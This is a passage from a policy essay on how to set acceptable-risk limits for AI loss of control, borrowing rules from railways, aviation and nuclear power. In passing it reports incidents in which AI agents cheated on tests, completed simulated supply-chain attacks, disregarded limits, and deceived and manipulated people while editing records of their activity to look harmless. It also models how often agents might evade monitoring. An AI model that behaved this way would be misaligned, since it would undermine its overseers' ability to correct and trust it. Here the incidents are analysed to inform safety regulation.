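The value of $c$ might be zero for some of these cases. At Davis-Besse, a small failure could lead to a severe accident through the same physical process, a core overheating without enough water. AISI's agents were trying to finish a task, and none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has no obvious reason to take permanent control of anything. An agent that almost succeeded in resisting a determined attempt to shut it down would be a closer near miss for strict loss of control. The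 Trajectory Labs agents that got back to Epoch's site are a weak example, though their instructions included repeated orders never to give up.

Someone more worried can answer that the agents disregarded limits because those limits kept them from reaching a goal, and that a much more capable agent with the same tendency would be hard to stop whatever its goal was. On this view, today's incidents are small mainly because today's agents aren't capable enough to cause larger ones, and AISI's December result is a reason to expect larger incidents.

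However, minor and severe accidents sometimes have different causes. BP took its improving record on everyday injuries as a sign that its Texas City refinery was safe, before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. Those injuries had little to do with the neglected equipment behind the explosion.

AISI's tests may show the same problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that two OpenAI models cheated on cybersecurity tasks at almost the same rate, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in the later simulation, GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, while Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Sol may be better at finishing such attacks. Either way, the rate of minor misbehaviour would have been a poor guide to the rate of serious misbehaviour.

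A modeller could also try to extrapolate from the sizes of past incidents to the likelihood of much worse ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. But the result depends heavily on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. If an incident ten times as bad is ten times as rare, one that is 100,000 times as bad will occur once for every 100,000 of today's. If it is 100 times as rare, one that is 100,000 times as bad will occur once for every ten billion. There is no way to tell which pattern is right, or whether it continues up to human extinction, from a handful of incidents that were not very damaging and have no agreed scale of severity.

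Some organisations rank warning signs instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale runs from 0, normal operation, to 5, where people can no longer correct the system and it does large-scale harm. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in ordinary use, evidence of strategic concealment, and cases that combine three or more of the warning signs. AISI's incident has features of both levels because it began in a controlled test, but the agent deceived people, tried to manipulate them and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The scale can help officials decide when to pay attention, but it doesn't give the chance of moving from one level to the next.

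Developers could supply some of what is missing by publishing how many runs their agents make and in what settings, reporting every serious attempt that a safeguard stopped, and saying which safeguards remained. A modeller could then use this to update a Bayesian network, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. OpenAI's disclosure about the email scripts is the kind of report that aviation depends on, since it describes something that hadn't yet done harm. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure. To calculate anything from the case, an outsider would also need to know how many agents had their context reset in the same way and how many of them wrote something similar.

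## How much risk is acceptable with nothing to compare it with

Even if outsiders had all the records they lack, and everyone agreed that an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance per year of permanently escaping human control, a regulator would still have to decide whether that risk was acceptable. Railways, airlines and nuclear plants have rules for such decisions, but most of those rules start from a risk people already lived with.

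### Three railway rules

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes three ways to decide whether a new system is safe enough. The French one is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". Under this rule, a driverless metro may have kinds of accident that older lines never had, as long as it is no more dangerous overall than the line it replaces.

GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, so it needs a predecessor. If the predecessor is the world before AI, the permitted risk of losing control is zero, and any system that could conceivably escape control fails the test. If the predecessor is last year's AI model, a new model can pass easily, but the accepted risk can rise gradually with each release.

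The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the death rate from natural causes among children aged about 5 to 15, which is the lowest of any age group. In rich countries it is roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that to a person's risk of death, or 1 in 100,000 a year. MEM can be applied to AI because it requires only mortality figures and no earlier system for comparison.

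Britain's rule is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth. This rule also works without an earlier world to compare with, and it can be very demanding when the possible harm is extinction. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one in a million. It would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, at a cost of $125,000 each. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the developer would clearly have to pay for the safeguard.

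If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite, and no system could pass. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, offers ALARP, the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", as a way around this problem. But ALARP helps only if the harm is finite, because otherwise no safeguard is too expensive and the developer can never stop adding them. ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk. Unless somebody adds one, a developer that has done everything reasonably practicable has met the rule even if it still faces a 5% chance of disaster.

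### Where the fixed limits came from

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

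$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. An engineer can use the limit for a completely new design, but regulators could justify it only because people were already flying and seemed to tolerate the danger.

Nuclear regulators commonly want reactor core damage to occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also aims for a plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in Britain, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

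People can check the core-damage limit against experience. The world's commercial reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or five where the limit would allow about two. One tsunami caused three of the five, and the reactors were old designs, but critics can still base their arguments on the record.

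### Eight billion deaths

If loss of control killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it would equal the yearly chance of the event. This makes the limits on individual risk easy to apply.

| Rule | Highest yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for nuclear risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| MEM | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
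| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| American nuclear safety goal | About 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| One expected death a year | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

The last row is one death divided by 8 billion people, which gives 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one in 10 billion. The strictest limit in the table is 800,000 times as strict as the loosest.

The rules for individuals are too lenient here because they were written for local accidents. A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year seems modest for a person who lives beside a railway, but for 8 billion people it allows 80,000 expected deaths a year, which hardly anyone would call a small risk. Many regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The Dutch guideline for chemical plants allows an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years, and the permitted frequency falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold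 increase in deaths. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the guideline would allow one extinction in about 6 × 10²² years, which mainly shows that it was not written for risks of this size.

One could instead adapt MEM to the whole species. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so their natural risk of extinction is around 1 in a million a year. A twentieth of that is 1 in 20 million a year. This is perhaps the most sensible of these figures, though it still assumes that people would accept a risk from a company if it were comparable to a natural one.

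### Why nobody can show that a system meets the limit

By the rule of three, a developer would need about 24 billion years of operation without a disaster to support a claim, from experience alone, that the risk is 1 in 8 billion a year. Running a million systems at once would reduce this to 24,000 years, if the systems were independent. Even showing that the risk meets the MEM limit would take 300,000 system-years, and the systems would have to stay the same throughout.

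Aviation engineers estimate the risk of very rare failures without waiting a billion hours, by combining failure rates for parts they have tested. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. AI developers have no such rates for a model's motives, and their safeguards may not be independent, because the same cause could make several fail.

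The argument for safety may also contain a mistake. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 8 billion, but one in 1,000 such calculations has a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is really 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then

$$0.999 \times 1.25 \times 10^{-10} + 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-6}.$$

That is 8,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. A developer would have to be almost impossibly sure of its own reasoning to claim a risk of one in 10 billion.

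Current estimates are above these limits. The tournament superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% about 1 in 2,600. Even the 0.12% from the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration averages about 1 in 64,000 a year, which is above the MEM limit. These estimates cover all AI, while MEM applies to one technical system, and forecasters have no proven skill with numbers this small. Still, anyone who accepts the sceptics' figure and considers the risk acceptable needs a reason to allow AI more risk than a railway.

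If regulators enforced the strictest limit, 1 in 8 billion, the choice of who has to prove what would matter more than the number. Nobody can prove that an advanced system's risk is above or below that limit, so no such system could pass if the burden of proof were on developers, and almost every one would pass if it were on critics.

Limits are more useful when the harm from losing control is bounded. If the worst case is 1,000 deaths, a limit of one expected death a year allows the event once in 1,000 years. A regulator could also limit how often an earlier event happens, such as an agent running outside its operator's control for more than a day, as nuclear regulators do with core damage. Inspectors could count these events, but, as with near misses, nobody knows how often they would lead to something much worse.

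### Turning a limit into a test

A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and harm that a developer won't exceed. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must act, such as a model being able to copy itself to another company's servers. Risk thresholds are better justified because people care about harm, but capability thresholds are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should play a more direct part in these decisions.

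A risk threshold for misuse can limit how much an AI system raises the chance of an attack. Koessler and colleagues treat an AI system acting against people's wishes as a new risk, so the threshold for it has to limit the total risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer allows a severe escape once in 100,000 years. It expects agents to try to evade monitoring ten times a year, and thinks one successful evasion in 1,000 would lead to a severe escape. If $m$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the limit requires

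$$10 \times m \times 0.001 \leq 10^{-5}, \quad \text{or} \quad m \leq 0.1\%.$$

With a tenfold safety margin, the developer would act if agents told to evade monitoring succeeded more than 0.01% of the time. It could check that a model is below this threshold with 30,000 test runs in which no agent succeeds, which is expensive but possible. However, the result depends just as much on the figures of ten attempts and one in 1,000, which the tests don't measure. If agents try 10,000 times a year, a model at the 0.01% threshold exceeds the original limit by a factor of 100.

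Apollo Research finds no consensus on which capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, or how much of each would be dangerous. A developer can still choose a threshold, but can't show that it is the right one.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends sorting AI systems into several tiers of risk instead of setting a single limit. The tiers might be called acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable, with safeguards fixed in advance for each. In the memo's example, a 1% chance of serious harm could be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Developers would classify a system repeatedly, from before its main training until after its release, and would not deploy it if safeguards couldn't bring it down to an acceptable tier.

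According to the memo, numbers are preferable where a risk has a baseline and a track record, as cyber attacks do. It describes the severity of loss of control as hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. For risks that can't be quantified, it recommends tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. If that fails too, it says developers should base the tiers on capabilities.

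For loss of control, the top tier might be an agent that nobody can shut down, and a lower tier might be an agent that copies itself to an outside server but stops when told to. Officials could agree on how to respond to each case without agreeing on how likely it is. But a system might go straight from the lowest tier to the highest, and a response that begins at the top tier would be too late.

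In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) cover eight categories of risk, including loss of human oversight, deception and discrimination. They recommend generous safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because waiting for reliable estimates could mean acting after the harm. They also recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. That works for their misuse categories, but loss of human oversight has no such base case. A developer would have to rely on the safety margin, and it is hard to know how large that should be without an estimate of the risk.

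### Risks that nobody may take

Some people would rather forbid the worst outcomes than set a limit for them. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat some dangers as intolerable however well people manage them.

Touzet and colleagues want to combine such prohibitions with probabilistic limits. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "*must* be zero", and that developers should have to prove those harms can't happen. Ordinary probability estimates would cover the rest. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine fixed requirements with probabilities. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies hulls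 only on evidence that inspectors can verify, which rules out probability estimates.

These requirements don't make the probability of disaster zero, though. An airliner that meets the requirement to climb on one engine has been shown to survive losing the other, but it can still lose both, as one did over New York in 2009 after hitting a flock of geese.

Touzet and colleagues accept that AI developers can't yet supply even this kind of proof. Nobody can list every accident a general-purpose model might cause, models sometimes find ways around their rules, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for urgent research into provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, a strict reading of their rule would forbid any system that might cause such a harm. They don't go that far, and they leave policymakers to decide how much risk is tolerable.

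A prohibition is easier to enforce if it covers an action instead of an outcome. The mine ban forbids countries to make, stockpile or use mines, and inspectors can look for all three. Similarly, a law could forbid developers to let an agent change its own monitoring or reach the files that contain its weights. This fits Apollo's advice to focus on where a system works, which tools it has and what it is allowed to do. Such a ban wouldn't guarantee safety, but an inspector could tell whether a company obeyed it.

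### What developers have to do now

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of AI but sets no limit for it. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, each developer chooses the level of risk it will accept. It must set this level in advance, using measurable tiers based on what its models can do, so that it can't relax the standard when a release is due. It may go ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable, and it must explain why in a report to the regulator. The Code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for later gains in capability, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people bypass or disable. They find that companies often leave the margin out.

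Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Most of the resulting frameworks define capabilities but are vague about the risk.

- **Anthropic's** July 2026 policy puts no number on how much sabotage would have to raise the odds of a catastrophe to count as doing so "substantially".
- **OpenAI's** April 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has thresholds for AI that improves itself, but treats self-copying and undermining safeguards as research topics without thresholds.
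- **Google DeepMind's** September 2025 framework has warning levels for models that might be able to undermine human control, and calls this part exploratory.
- **xAI's** August 2025 framework has a number. It accepts a model if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

The xAI rule can be measured, but it is hard to see what chance of losing control corresponds to a model lying 49% of the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 4% for how well it sets its risk tolerance. The developer says it won't tolerate "severe harm" but doesn't define the term, and it has no criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment. According to the review, the developer will operate with some level of tolerance anyway, so it might as well state that level.

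### Whether benefits can offset the risk

People accept dangerous things that are useful, and AI could be extremely useful. Suppose an AI system would speed up medicine enough to save a million lives a year. Counting only people alive today, the benefit equals the expected loss when the yearly chance of extinction is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{8{,}000}.$$

Someone who accepts this reasoning would tolerate a risk more than ten times the MEM limit, or about a 1.2% chance of extinction over a century. Risk managers in other fields sometimes allow similar trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which one risk may rise if others fall by at least as much. Under this principle, an AI system that made pandemics much less likely could be allowed to pose somewhat more risk of its own.

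However, the calculation leaves out future generations, and anyone who counts them will accept far less risk. It also compares having the system with never having it, when the real alternative may be to wait. If a year's delay leads to a million deaths but lowers the overall chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000, waiting saves more lives in expectation. Both quantities are hard to measure well. Caputo and colleagues think benefits could justify some increase in risk, but only after researchers have learned to measure both the benefits and the risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to very uncertain dangers, because it is hard to apply to public goods and to harms that have no price.

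### Who may accept it, and for how many systems

Human extinction would also kill people who gain less from AI. None of them could opt out of that risk, whereas a passenger can decide not to fly and a town can campaign against a reactor. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of a risk limit an important political question that governments currently leave to AI companies. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit for AI, and Raman and colleagues want to involve a wide range of people, including the public.

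Companies can argue that they understand the systems better and that regulators are slow. That is a good reason to let them estimate the risk, but not to let them decide how much of it other people should bear. Governments have a weaker version of the same problem, since voters in one country can't consent for people in another. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying people about how much risk they would tolerate, or inferring it from the risks they already take. But people accept much more danger from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them, and nobody has ever made an informed choice about extinction that we could infer a limit from.

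Whoever sets the limit also has to decide what it applies to. Airliners fly roughly 100 million hours a year, so the aviation limit would allow about one failure a decade. If 10 million AI agents ran continuously, they would work almost 88 billion hours a year, and the same limit per agent-hour would allow about 88 catastrophes a year. With a limit per model, the total risk allowed would not grow with the hours agents work, but it would still grow with the number of models.

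Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts the risk from all companies together. If the risks from 20 models are small and add up, dividing a world limit of one in a million a year equally among them gives each model a limit of 1 in 20 million. When another company releases a model, the others have to give up part of their share or the total rises. No international body has the power to divide the risk in this way. Under the EU Code, five companies could each set a limit of one in a million and stay within it, while their combined risk reached nearly five in a million.
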